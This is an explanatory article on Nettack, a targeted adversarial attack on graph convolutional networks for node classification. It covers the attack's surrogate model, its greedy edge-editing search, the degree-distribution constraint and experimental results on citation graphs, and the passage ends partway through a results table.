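# Nettack: how a targeted attack on graph neural networks works, and what its margin and failure rate show about a defence

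## What does a graph neural network do, and how can it be attacked?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes, some of them joined by edges. Its most common task is node classification. The model receives one large graph in which the classes of a few nodes are known, and it predicts the classes of the others from their own features and those of the nodes around them. Typical uses are finding the role of a protein in an interaction network, the type of a customer in an online shop or the topic of a scientific paper. Because the prediction for a node depends partly on other nodes, an attacker may be able to change it by adding or removing a few edges. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presents Nettack, an algorithm that searches for such edits against one chosen node at a time.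 Researchers who build more resistant networks often test them against it.

Many of these tests use citation networks. Cora, a popular one, holds 2,708 papers on machine learning. Each paper is a node, and each citation between two papers is an edge. A paper's class is its topic, one of seven, such as neural networks, theory or probabilistic methods. Its features record which of 1,433 words occur in it.

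Two matrices represent the citations between papers and the words in them. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per paper, with a 1 where either paper cites the other and a 0 elsewhere, so it doesn't record the direction of a citation. The feature matrix X has one row per paper and one column per word. A paper's degree is its number of edges, which equals the sum of its row in A. The average degree in Cora is about four.

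Papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, a tendency called homophily. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) measures it as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. The share is 0.804 on a slightly trimmed version of Cora, and it would be around one in seven if citations ignored topic. Some graphs show the opposite tendency, called heterophily. In a patent network that Zhu and colleagues also studied, the share is only 0.134.

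### The graph convolutional network

The standard GNN, and the one Zügner and colleagues set out to fool, is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. In its usual two-layer form it is a single line:

Z = softmax( Â σ( Â X W₁ ) W₂ )

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- X W₁ condenses the 1,433 word entries of each paper into a short vector, 16 numbers long in Kipf and Welling's experiments on Cora. W₁ is a table of weights that training adjusts.
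- Â, placed in front, replaces each paper's vector with a weighted average of that vector and those of its neighbours.
- σ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero.
- W₂, a second table of trained weights, turns the 16 numbers into seven scores, one per topic, and the outer Â averages over the neighbours once more.
- softmax rescales the seven scores into probabilities that add up to one. Each row of Z holds the probabilities for one paper, and the largest is the prediction.

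The matrix Â is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments. The first adds a self-loop, an edge from every paper to itself, so that a paper's own words stay in the average. The second is a normalisation that stops papers with many citations from swamping the rest: the weight between papers u and v is 1/√((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)), where d is the degree. (These weights need not add up to exactly one, so "average" is slightly loose.)

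Training picks the W₁ and W₂ that give the labelled papers' true topics the highest probability. Kipf and Welling used 20 labelled papers per topic, 140 in all, and the GCN then classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly. A network given the same words but no citations classified 55.1% correctly. One round of averaging provides much of the gain. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that adding the graph raised accuracy from 53% to 71% for one-layer networks and from 56% to 80% for two-layer networks.

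The formula also limits how far away a paper can be and still affect a node's prediction. The first averaging combines each paper's vector with those of its direct neighbours. The second averages the resulting vectors, which brings in the neighbours' neighbours. The words of papers three or more steps away have no effect. In matrix terms, the weights come from Â², whose entry for two papers is zero unless a path of at most two edges joins them. A node's prediction therefore depends on its two-hop neighbourhood, and an attacker has to change something there to alter it.

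### How one edge changes a prediction

Suppose a paper on neural networks has a single citation and, for simplicity, the model averages only once, with equal weights. Each paper's own words give it a score, which is positive for neural networks and negative for theory. The target paper scores 0.2 and its one neighbour scores 0.5 (the numbers are invented), so the average is 0.35 and the prediction is correct. If an attacker links the target to a paper full of theory vocabulary that scores −1.0, the average falls to −0.1 and the prediction flips. The target's own score is still positive, but its weight in the average has fallen from a half to a third. If the target had ten neighbours at 0.5 each, the same link would only lower the average from 0.47 to 0.35. This is why nodes with many neighbours (high-degree nodes) are harder to attack.

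In a real GCN the degree of the new neighbour matters too. If a new edge raises the target's degree from three to four, the weight of the target's own vector falls from 1/4 to 1/5 in each layer. A new neighbour that ends up with two edges gets a weight of about 0.26, more than the target itself, while one with fifty edges gets about 0.06. An attacker therefore gains more by linking the target to an obscure paper on the wrong topic than to a famous one, and Zhu and colleagues found that Nettack tends to pick low-degree nodes for its new links.

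They also proved that the example reflects a general pattern, at least for a simplified linear GNN on a homophilous graph in which the nodes near the target all have the same degree. A single edit there hurts the target's prediction only if it adds a link to a node of another class or removes a link to a node of the same class. The theorem's assumptions are strong, but the pattern held on real data. All 150 successful one-edge attacks by Nettack on Cora made the graph less homophilous, and all but one added an edge. The theory differs for heterophilous graphs, where adding a link between two nodes of the same class can hurt the prediction if both have a high degree.

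In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran Nettack on a node of degree three in Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora, and allowed it to change words as well as edges. Nettack changed only edges. It removed the link to a paper that shared some vocabulary with the target and added links to two papers that shared none. Across the attacks they examined, changing features alone generally failed to change a prediction. They attribute this to the averaging, which makes a GCN depend so heavily on a node's nearest neighbours that an attacker who controls the neighbours controls most of the input. The same averaging gave the 26-point gain in accuracy on Cora, so a defender who removed it would lose that gain.

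### Before or after training

An attacker can edit the graph before or after the model is trained. In an evasion attack, the edits come after training, so only Â changes and the weights W₁ and W₂ stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the model learns its weights from the edited graph. Günnemann explains in the textbook chapter *Graph Neural Networks* that poisoning is the harder problem to solve because every candidate edit also changes the weights that training would produce. The search for the best edits therefore contains a second optimisation problem, which is training the model.

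Evasion and poisoning are easy to tell apart when the data points are independent, as with photographs. The distinction is harder to draw for node classification on Cora, which is usually done in the transductive setting, where the test papers are already in the graph during training, with their words and citations, and only their topics are missing. (In the inductive setting, the test nodes arrive later.) Editing a test paper's citations therefore also changes the training data. Zügner and colleagues concluded that evasion is unrealistic here, since the operator would have to train the model on the manipulated graph anyway, and after a first comparison of the two they reported only poisoning results. Günnemann later wrote, more mildly, that poisoning is the more natural choice for transductive learning but that any combination is worth studying.

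Evasion tests in this setting have a second problem, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. A model trained on the clean graph can in principle memorise it. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a trivial defence that stores the clean graph and substitutes it for any edited one. This defence loses no accuracy and is perfectly robust to every evasion attack, but it would be useless on a graph that changes for legitimate reasons. The paper then shows that training can produce something close to it. A flexible GNN, trained on attacked graphs with guessed labels for the test nodes, kept almost constant accuracy on Cora under severe edits because it had memorised which features went with which guessed label. *EvA* (2025), which presents a newer attack, also warns that transductive tests can give a false sense of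 robustness.

For an ordinary GCN, the choice between the two settings made only a small difference in one benchmark. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, allowed Nettack one change per target on Cora. The GCN misclassified 29.6% of the targets when it stayed fixed and 33.5% when they retrained it on the edited graph, so retraining did not repair the damage.

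### What the attacker wants, can touch and knows

Nettack is a targeted attack, which means it tries to make the model misclassify one node, called the target node. A global attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole graph. A global attacker must find a single edited graph that spoils many predictions at once, whereas a targeted attacker can choose different edits for each target. When researchers report that an attack failed on some share of target nodes, they have run a separate attack on each one, starting from the clean graph every time. Elsewhere in machine learning, a "targeted" attack is one that forces a particular wrong answer, but Nettack succeeds if the model assigns the target node to any wrong class.

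The attacker may also lack access to the target. Zügner and colleagues therefore distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, where edits are allowed. In a direct attack, the target is itself the attacker node, and the attacker adds or removes its edges. In an influencer attack, the attacker makes edits only at other nodes. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the prediction for another account that he does not control. In a citation network, the attacker would leave the target's citations alone and tamper with those of the papers it cites. Such edits reach the target only through the second round of averaging and are diluted on the way. Zhu and colleagues prove that direct edits do more harm in their simplified network.

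Attacks are usually sorted into three levels by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the trained weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither weights nor labels and can at most query the model and see its output. Nettack falls between the two, in what Ngo and colleagues call the gray-box setting, where the attacker has the graph, the features and the training labels, but not the trained model. The attacker trains a simpler surrogate model, uses it to choose the edits, and relies on those edits also working against the real model. The attacker may also know only part of the graph. When Zügner and colleagues showed Nettack only the tenth of Cora nearest to the target, direct attacks still did significant damage, while influencer attacks needed about three quarters of the graph.

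Günnemann recommends the white-box setting for strong claims of robustness, since a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less. The reverse does not hold, because a network may resist edits computed on a plain surrogate but fail against an adaptive attack, one designed with the defence in mind.

### Two attacks from 2018

Before 2018, researchers did not know whether GNNs were fragile. Neural networks for images were known to fail after tiny, deliberate changes, but Zügner and colleagues observed that using a graph could make a network either more or less robust. A prediction that draws on many nodes might be steadier than one that draws on a single input, or a change at one node might spread to others. In August 2018, they presented Nettack at the KDD conference in London as the first study of such attacks on graphs with node features.

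In the same year, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. Their attack, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Dai and colleagues describe the two projects as parallel, while Zügner and colleagues call RL-S2V the second attack. The program edits one edge at a time, choosing first one endpoint and then the other, so it doesn't have to score every possible pair of nodes. It receives a reward of 1 if the model misclassifies the target at the end and −1 if not. It needs only the predicted labels, not gradients or a surrogate, so it works as a black-box attack. It is purely an evasion attack, meaning that it targets a model already trained.

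In their test on Cora, the attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target but could not add any. RL-S2V lowered the accuracy of a GCN from 81.0% to 71.2%. Trying every permitted deletion, which gives the largest drop possible under that rule, lowered it to 70.7%, so RL-S2V had found nearly all the weak points the rule allowed it to exploit. Even that largest drop amounts to only about one in eight of the papers that the GCN had classified correctly, compared with the 29.6% that Ngo and colleagues measured for Nettack with one change. The two experiments chose their targets differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if the most harmful edits are mostly additions, which Nettack can make.

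## How does Nettack choose which edges to change?

Nettack chooses its edits using its surrogate model, a simplified GCN. It scores every edit the rules allow, makes the most damaging one, and then rescores the edits on the changed graph. The surrogate is simple enough that a short formula gives the exact effect of any edit, so Nettack can score thousands of candidates in each round without a full run of the network for each one.

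### The attacker's problem

Zügner and colleagues state the attacker's task as a search over graphs. The attacker starts from the adjacency matrix A and the feature matrix X and looks for an edited pair, A′ and X′, that makes the network favour a wrong class for the target node v as strongly as possible:

maximise, over all allowed (A′, X′), the value of max over c ≠ c_old of [ ln Z(v, c) − ln Z(v, c_old) ]

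Here c_old is the target's original class, and Z holds the probabilities the network computes on the edited graph. The inner maximum selects the most probable wrong class, so the attacker doesn't have to choose one in advance. If the value in brackets is above zero, the network misclassifies the target.

Every edge that Nettack adds or deletes must have at least one end at an attacker node, and the total number of changes must not exceed the budget Δ. Each added or deleted edge counts as one change, and so does each changed word.

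Even under these rules, there are too many combinations of edits to try them all. In a direct attack on Cora, the attacker has 2,707 possible edge edits, one for each other paper, and each edit either deletes an existing edge or adds a missing one. With a budget of five edits, that makes about 1.2 quadrillion combinations. The attacker also can't make a small change and watch how the prediction responds, as they could by slightly darkening a pixel in a photograph, because an edge is either present or absent.

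Poisoning makes this a two-level problem, because the attacker would have to train a new network to evaluate each combination of edits. Earlier attacks on models such as logistic regression used gradients for such problems. Zügner and colleagues ruled out this approach for GNNs because the edits are discrete and the networks have too many parameters.

Nettack sidesteps the retraining. As Zügner and colleagues explain in a later summary, they train the surrogate model once, on the clean graph, and keep its weights fixed during the search. Nettack therefore always selects its edits as if for an evasion attack on the surrogate. Evasion and poisoning tests differ only in what the experimenter does with the real network afterwards. (Two of the three authors later published a different attack that does work on the two-level problem directly, by taking gradients through the training process.)

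### A GCN without the non-linearity

The surrogate is the two-layer GCN with one part missing. Removing the non-linear function σ from its formula gives

Z′ = softmax( Â Â X W₁ W₂ ) = softmax( Â² X W )

With nothing left between them, the two rounds of averaging merge into one matrix, Â², and the two tables of weights merge into one table, W. On Cora, W has 1,433 rows and seven columns, one weight for each pair of a word and a topic. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) notes that this model resembles SGC, a simplified GCN that other researchers use as a classifier in its own right.

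The softmax can go as well. The logarithm of a softmax probability equals the raw score of that class minus a term that is the same for every class. The attacker cares only about the difference between two classes, and in a difference the common term cancels. What remains is the surrogate loss:

L = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â² X W](v, c) − [Â² X W](v, c_old)

This is the classification margin with its sign reversed, measured on raw scores instead of probabilities. It is positive when the surrogate misclassifies the target.

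In this formula, each row of XW belongs to one paper and records how strongly that paper's own words point to each of the seven topics. The target's scores are a weighted sum of these rows, and the weights are the entries in the target's row of Â². XW doesn't depend on the graph, so adding or deleting an edge changes only the weights. To predict the effect of an edit, the attacker only needs to compute the target's new row of Â².

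In their experiments, Zügner and colleagues trained the surrogate on the labels of a tenth of the nodes and used another tenth to decide when to stop training. They attacked only test nodes that had been classified correctly before the attack, so either the predicted class or the true class can serve as c_old, since the two are the same.

Because of this simplification, the edits that hurt the surrogate most may not be the ones that hurt the real network most. A GCN's σ sets some of its 16 intermediate numbers to zero, depending on the neighbourhood, and the surrogate can't reproduce this. In experiments, though, the edits chosen using the surrogate mostly work on a real GCN too.

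### One edit at a time

Even on the surrogate, finding the best combination of edits is intractable, so Nettack proceeds greedily:

1. List every edit that the rules allow on the current graph.
2. Compute the surrogate loss that each of them would produce.
3. Make the edit with the highest loss.
4. Go back to the start, unless the budget is used up.

The loop continues after the surrogate's prediction flips, using the rest of the budget to widen the surrogate's margin in favour of the wrong class. This leaves some room for error in case the real network's prediction is harder to change than the surrogate's.

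Suppose a graph has five nodes, two classes and the edges 0–1, 1–2 and 3–4, and node 0 is the target. In XW, the score for the target's true class is 1 higher than the score for the wrong class at nodes 0, 1 and 2, and 1 lower at nodes 3 and 4. Before the attack, nodes 3 and 4 have no connection to the target. The target's row of Â² gives a weight of 0.417 to node 0, 0.340 to node 1 and 0.167 to node 2. The true class scores 1 higher at all three, so the surrogate margin is 0.417 + 0.340 + 0.167 = 0.924.

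A direct attack has four possible edits in each round, one for each other node. The table lists the margin each edit would produce, and Nettack picks the edit with the lowest margin.

| Edge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | delete: 1.000 | **delete: −0.090** | add: 0.333 |
| 0–2 | add: 1.000 | add: 0.555 | add: 0.333 |
| 0–3 | **add: 0.333** | delete: 0.924 | delete: 1.000 |
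| 0–4 | add: 0.333 | add: 0.070 | **add: −0.333** |

In round 1, linking the target (node 0) to node 3 or node 4 works equally well because the two nodes are symmetric. Suppose Nettack picks node 3. The new link gives node 3 a weight of 0.222 and node 4, now two steps away, a weight of 0.136. It also raises the target's degree, which lowers the weights of nodes 0, 1 and 2 to 0.333, 0.222 and 0.136. The wrong-class nodes exactly cancel out nodes 1 and 2, leaving only the target's own weight of 0.333.

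The second edit deletes the link to node 1, which removes nodes 1 and 2 from the target's neighbourhood. The margin becomes 0.417 − 0.340 − 0.167 = −0.090, and the surrogate misclassifies the target. A third edit adds a link to node 4, so that nodes 0, 3 and 4 form a triangle and each has a weight of one third. The margin is then 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −0.333.

The entry for 0–1 shows why Nettack has to recompute all scores in every round. Deleting this edge at the start would have been a mistake for the attacker, because it would have left the target with no neighbours and raised the margin to 1. Once the target has a link to node 3, deleting 0–1 is the best edit available.

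Greedy search can miss such combinations because an edit that helps only alongside another may never be chosen on its own. On this small graph, no other set of one, two or three direct edits gives a lower margin than the ones greedy search finds. This isn't guaranteed in general, so when Nettack fails, a successful set of edits may still exist, even on the surrogate.

Implementation details can also affect whether the attack succeeds. GreatX, an open-source library of attacks and defences for graphs, forbids edits that would leave a node without any edges, which rules out deleting 0–1 in round 1. GreatX then removes that edit from its list permanently, whereas the published algorithm makes a new list in each round. On the five-node graph, with the degree test described below switched off, GreatX would add 0–4 in round 2 and end with a margin of 0.070, so the attack would fail. The published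 algorithm succeeds with the same budget of two edits.

An influencer attack uses the same loop with a different list of candidate edges. Zügner and colleagues chose five of the target's neighbours at random as attacker nodes. GreatX instead scores the removal of each of the target's links and picks the five neighbours whose links would hurt the prediction most if removed. Each attacker node can then gain or lose an edge to any node except itself and the target. On Cora, this gives about 13,500 candidates per round, compared with 2,707 in a direct attack.

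### How a single update replaces a full calculation

For each of these candidates, Nettack needs the target's new row of Â². Multiplying the full matrices every time would take too long, but Zügner and colleagues prove that Nettack can update each entry of the row in constant time, meaning that the number of steps doesn't grow with the size of the graph.

The reason is easiest to see from what an entry of Â² consists of. Write d̃ for a node's degree plus one, which counts its self-loop. For the target v and a different node u,

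[Â²](v, u) = ( a/d̃_v + a/d̃_u + Σ 1/d̃_k ) / √(d̃_v d̃_u)

where a is 1 if v and u share an edge and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all nodes k that are neighbours of both. The bracket collects the routes of two steps from v to u. A direct edge counts twice because the spare step can go round the self-loop at either end, and every common neighbour adds one more route. (For the target's own entry, the bracket is 1/d̃_v plus the sum of 1/d̃_k over its neighbours.)

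Adding or deleting the edge between two nodes m and n changes d̃ by one at m and n only, and adds or removes only the routes that use this edge. In the bracket, only the two terms for the direct edge and the two terms for k = m and k = n can change. To compute the new entry, Nettack multiplies the old entry by the old square root to recover the bracket, replaces the old values of these terms with the new ones, and divides by the new square root.

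In the five-node graph, the bracket for nodes 0 and 1 starts at 1/2 + 1/3. Adding the edge 0–3 raises d̃ of node 0 from two to three, so the bracket becomes 1/3 + 1/3. Dividing by √(3 × 3) gives the new weight of 0.222. The entry for node 4 was zero before the edit. The new edge makes node 3 a common neighbour of node 4 and the target, which adds a term of 1/3, and dividing by √(3 × 2) gives 0.136. Both weights match the full calculation.

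The total running time of the algorithm is of the order

O( Δ · |𝒜| · ( N · t + D ) )

where |𝒜| is the number of attacker nodes, N the number of nodes in the graph, t the number of nodes in the target's two-hop neighbourhood and D the number of distinct words. Each factor corresponds to a part of the loop. There are Δ rounds. In each of them, every attacker node has up to N possible edge edits, and scoring one edit means updating about t entries. The D accounts for word edits, which take constant time each.

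If 40 papers lie within two steps of a target in Cora, one round of a direct attack needs about 108,000 of these small updates, which is little work for a computer. Over five rounds, the attack scores about 13,500 candidate edits, while an exhaustive search would have to score 1.2 quadrillion combinations. Zügner and colleagues found that running time grew linearly with the number of edits and the number of attacker nodes, as expected from the formula. They processed the candidates one after another, but the scores within a round don't depend on each other, so computing them in parallel would be easy.

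### Why exact scores beat gradients

Most attacks on neural networks use gradients. A gradient measures how fast the loss changes as an input starts to change, and one calculation gives it for every input. An attacker can apply this to a graph by treating an entry of the adjacency matrix as a number between 0 and 1, computing the gradient at its current value, and extrapolating to estimate the effect of adding or removing the edge. Zügner and colleagues argue in their conference slides that this is unreliable because the loss can be far from linear between 0 and 1.

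The five-node graph has both kinds of error. When the entry for 0–3 begins to rise from 0, the margin falls at a rate of 1.31 per unit. Extrapolating that rate to a full edge gives a margin of −0.389, which would mean that a single edit is enough for the attack to succeed. The true margin is 0.333, because the fall levels off as the degrees of both nodes grow.

For the deletion of 0–1, the gradient gets even the direction wrong. It predicts that the margin will fall from 0.924 to 0.859, but the margin rises to 1. Reducing the edge's weight a little does lower the margin slightly, but removing the edge entirely leaves a node that depends only on its own words. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the actual changes in loss on real data, the gradients often approximated the changes poorly, and some had the wrong sign.

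Gradients are available for any differentiable network, including many defended ones, while Nettack's formula holds only for its own linear surrogate. An attacker therefore can't account for a particular defence simply by inserting it into the formula.

### Changing words

For edits to words, the gradient is exact. The surrogate's scores are linear in X, so as long as the strongest wrong class c stays the same, adding word i to paper u changes the loss by [Â²](v, u) · (W(i, c) − W(i, c_old)), and deleting it changes the loss by the opposite amount. In each round Nettack compares the best word edit with the best edge edit and makes the more harmful one. It may delete any word, but it may add only words that would not look out of place. Zügner and colleagues test for this with a second graph, in which two words share an edge if they occur together in at least one paper. Nettack may add a word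 only if a one-step random walk, starting from a random word in the paper, has more than half the highest possible probability of reaching any word. Words that occur alongside almost everything contribute little to this probability, so a link to the paper through such words alone isn't enough. Without the test, the words Nettack inserted most often into papers on neural networks included "david", which no paper in that class had originally contained. With the test they included "probabilistic" and "bayesian", which had occurred 25 and 28 times. On Cora, edge edits changed the surrogate loss more than word edits did, and a mixture of both needed around three changes to make the surrogate misclassify a target.

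### Keeping the degrees plausible

Nettack's edge changes must keep the graph's degree distribution roughly the same as the original. A person can check whether an edited photograph looks odd, but nobody can spot a few extra edges in a drawing of a graph with thousands of nodes, so graphs need a different check. Zügner and colleagues argue that a budget limiting the number of changes isn't enough to keep an attack unnoticed, especially when a difficult target calls for a large one.

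In many real networks, most nodes have few edges and a small number have very many. This pattern often follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with x edges is roughly proportional to x^−α. A larger α means that nodes with many edges are rarer. Nettack tests whether a single power law fits the original and edited graphs together about as well as a separate power law for each. The test comes from *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions* (Bessi, 2015).

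The calculation uses only nodes whose degree is at least some minimum d_min, which GreatX sets to 2. Let n be the number of these nodes and S the sum of the logarithms of their degrees. Then

α ≈ 1 + n / ( S − n ln(d_min − ½) )

l = n ln α + n α ln d_min − (α + 1) S

Λ = 2 [ l(original) + l(edited) − l(both pooled) ]

The estimate of α describes how quickly high degrees become rare, and the log-likelihood l measures how well the fitted power law matches the data. Λ is the gain in fit from using two power laws instead of one. It is zero for identical graphs and grows as their degree distributions differ more. Nettack accepts an edit only if Λ stays below about 0.004. This check also takes constant time, because an edge edit changes only two degrees, which makes n and S easy to update.

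#### The sign correction

The minus sign in front of (α + 1) S is a correction. The conference version of the Nettack paper has a plus there, and Zügner and colleagues list it as an error on their website, with a note from December 2021 that the online version of the paper and their code now have the minus. The slip probably came from Bessi, whose likelihood implies a minus but whose logarithm of it has a plus. (The errata page also writes α − 1 where the paper writes α + 1. This makes no difference to the result, since the extra 2S cancels when one subtracts the pooled value from the separate ones.)

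Using a plus sign instead of the correct minus sign makes the test stricter, because the error doesn't cancel out. In a hypothetical graph roughly the size of Cora, 2,000 nodes have a degree of at least two, and the average logarithm of their degrees is 1.4. The target has three edges, and the attacker links it to nodes that have two edges each. With the minus sign, five new links give Λ ≈ 0.0030 and pass, while six give 0.0042 and fail. With the plus sign, Λ is more than twice as large for the same edits, and the attacker has to stop after three links.

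Widely used libraries still contain both versions. In GreatX, Nettack calls a version of the test with the minus sign, but the same file has a second version with the plus sign. DeepRobust has the plus sign in its shared code for the test. Two experimenters who apply nominally the same constraint with the same cut-off may therefore give their attackers different amounts of freedom.

#### Why 0.95?

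The cut-off of 0.004 follows from an unusual choice of p-value. When two large samples come from the same power law, Λ follows a χ² distribution with one degree of freedom. The p-value is the probability that such samples would give a Λ at least as large as the one observed. Statisticians commonly conclude that two samples differ when p is below 0.05, which here means Λ is above 3.84. At that level, they wrongly conclude that samples differ for one in twenty pairs from the same law.

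Zügner and colleagues argue that someone looking for manipulation would worry about the opposite mistake, overlooking a graph that an attacker has edited. They couldn't easily calculate the probability of this mistake, but it generally falls as the false alarm rate rises, so they set the critical p-value to 0.95. At this threshold, the test would flag 95% of pairs of samples from the same power law as suspicious. An edited graph that still passes counts as unnoticeable.

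Bessi's examples illustrate how strict Nettack's test is. Two samples of 100,000 numbers each, both drawn from a power law with α = 2, gave Λ = 0.0065. They would fail the test, even though they are indistinguishable by the usual standard (p = 0.94). When one sample came from a power law with α = 2.05 instead, Λ was 149.

Still, the 95% figure shouldn't be taken literally, because Bessi's test assumes two independent samples and an edited graph shares nearly all its degrees with the original. Λ therefore starts at zero and rises slowly with the first few edits. The estimate of α is also approximate. It comes from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), according to which the approximation is valid when the minimum value is large, and a minimum degree of 2 is small.

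In practice, the constraint still allows an attacker a fair number of edits. In the invented graph above, five links pass the test, which is as many edits as Zügner and colleagues' usual budget (the target's degree plus two) would allow. For small changes, Λ is roughly proportional to the square of the change in S divided by the number of nodes, so on a graph ten times as large with a similar degree distribution, the attacker could change S by about three times as much before reaching the cut-off. The choice of 0.95 does restrict attacks with large budgets, because on the same graph a cut-off at the conventional 0.05 would allow a change in S about thirty times as large.

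Zügner and colleagues compared the statistic Λ with and without the constraint, which keeps it under the cut-off. Without the constraint, the degree distribution of the edited graph moved further from the original as the edits accumulated. The constraint did little to protect the surrogate, which still misclassified Nettack's targets in both direct and influencer attacks.

The test uses only node degrees, so linking a neural-network paper to a theory paper that shares no words with it changes Λ exactly as much as linking it to a closely related paper of the same degree. Passing the test is also no evidence that the target still belongs to its original class after the edits, a separate question that affects how to interpret a failed attack.

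## How well does Nettack work on undefended networks?

An ordinary GCN misclassifies almost every target if Nettack can edit the target's own edges and has a budget slightly above the target's degree. If Nettack makes only one edit, or changes only words, most targets keep their correct class.

### The 2018 experiments

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on three graphs. Cora-ML is a citation network with 2,810 papers and 7,981 citations, and Citeseer is another, with 2,110 papers and 3,757 citations. PolBlogs has 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links between them. They ran the experiment five times on each graph, choosing the labelled nodes at random each time.

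Each run attacked 40 correctly classified test nodes. Ten had the highest classification margin (the score of the true class minus the best score of any other class), ten had the lowest, and 20 were chosen at random. Five runs gave 200 attacks per graph. Many later studies copied this protocol, although Ngo and colleagues object that it includes too few high-degree nodes.

The budget was the target's degree plus two edits, because nodes with more edges are harder to attack. For a paper with three citations, that is enough to delete all three and add two new ones. On PolBlogs, where the average degree is about 27, the budget for a typical target is about 29 edits.

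The table shows the percentage of targets that each network still classified correctly. These are poisoning results, so the experimenters retrained the network after each attack.

| Graph | Network | No attack | Nettack | Gradient attack | Random links | Nettack, influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 90 | 1 | 3 | 61 | 67 |
| Cora-ML | CLN | 84 | 17 | 18 | 52 | 68 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 82 | 2 | 10 | 46 | 59 |
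| Citeseer | GCN | 88 | 2 | 7 | 60 | 62 |
| Citeseer | CLN | 76 | 20 | 23 | 52 | 54 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 71 | 1 | 5 | 38 | 48 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 93 | 6 | 41 | 36 | 86 |
| PolBlogs | CLN | 92 | 47 | 55 | 56 | 62 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 63 | 6 | 37 | 30 | 91 |

Even without an attack, the GCN misclassifies 10% of the Cora-ML targets. This is probably because Zügner and colleagues chose targets that the surrogate had classified correctly, and the GCN's predictions sometimes differ from the surrogate's. After Nettack's edits, the GCN classifies only about two of the 200 targets correctly.

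The random baseline uses the class labels to link the target to random nodes of other classes. This follows the main rule for a harmful edit, yet 61% of the Cora-ML targets are still classified correctly. Most of Nettack's success comes from choosing which nodes of other classes to link to the target.

The gradient baseline adapts the fast gradient sign method, an attack on image classifiers, to change whole edges. It does almost as well as Nettack on Cora-ML. On PolBlogs, it leaves 41% of the targets correctly classified, compared with 6% for Nettack, and even the random links do more damage. Exact scores therefore have a large advantage over gradients on PolBlogs and a small one on the other two graphs.

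Influencer attacks, which don't change the target's own edges, are much weaker than direct attacks. On all three graphs, adding random links to the target hurt the GCN more than the edits Nettack chose elsewhere.

### Does the attack also work on a fixed network?

Zügner and colleagues plot their evasion results but give no percentages. The plot shows each Cora-ML target's margin, averaged over ten training runs, for a GCN with fixed weights and for one retrained on the edited graph. Direct attacks pushed almost every target's margin below zero in both cases. Influencer attacks had less effect, but some succeeded in both settings.

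They describe poisoning as generally the harder task for an attacker, but in later measurements on small citation graphs it succeeded more often than evasion. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) tested SGA, an attack that comes from *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* and uses the same linear surrogate as Nettack. With as many edits as the target had edges, SGA fooled a fixed GCN (evasion) on 82% of the Cora-ML targets and a retrained one (poisoning) on 95%. In the 2026 benchmark, Nettack with one edit also succeeded more often at poisoning, by about four percentage points. An evasion test with the 2018 settings would therefore probably leave somewhat more than 1% of the targets correctly classified, though still very few.

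### Other kinds of network

The table also covers two models that differ from the surrogate. The Column Network (CLN) is another neural network that combines information from neighbouring nodes. DeepWalk learns a vector for each node from random walks on the graph, without using features or class labels, and a simple classifier then predicts the node's class from it. Since DeepWalk doesn't use features, Nettack could only change edges in that test.

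DeepWalk was nearly as vulnerable as the GCN, even though it doesn't have the layers of averaging that Nettack's surrogate model imitates. CLN was harder to fool, especially on PolBlogs, where it still classified 47% of the targets correctly. DeepWalk's accuracy on PolBlogs rose from 63% to 91% after the influencer attack, which looks odd because it would mean that the edits helped. Zügner and colleagues don't explain this.

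*Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) tests Nettack independently, using edge edits only. It measures the false negative rate, the share of attacked positive-class nodes that a classifier misses. Nettack was the strongest attack in the study on a GCN. On LINE, another method that learns node vectors, Nettack produced a rate of 0.58, while the study's own attack reached 0.85. On collective classification methods, which infer a node's class from the classes of connected nodes, Nettack never produced a rate above 0.33. A model may therefore resist Nettack simply because it uses the graph differently from a GCN.

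### High-degree targets and partial knowledge

Zügner and colleagues also grouped the targets by degree. The share of correct predictions fell from 87.8% to 0.3% among targets with one to five edges, and from 100% to 5% among those with more than 100. High-degree nodes were only slightly harder to attack, but the attack's budget grew with the target's degree. When Ngo and colleagues used the same small budget for every target, high-degree nodes were much safer than low-degree ones.

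Zügner and colleagues tested an attacker who saw only part of the graph. They built this part outwards from the target, adding its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it reached a given size. They trained the surrogate on this part alone, used Nettack to choose edits there, copied the edits to the full graph and trained a GCN on the result. With 10% of the graph, a direct attack still worked but needed more edits than with full knowledge. The target's two-hop neighbourhood determines its prediction, so the attacker mainly loses training data for the surrogate and a wide choice of distant nodes to link to.

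### How many edges does it take?

The 2018 budget depends on the degree, so it doesn't show how much damage a given number of edits does. *DefenseVGAE* (2020) fills this gap with a test that allowed only edge edits and retrained the GCN after each attack. The percentage of Cora targets still classified correctly fell quickly as the number of edits rose:

| Edge edits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
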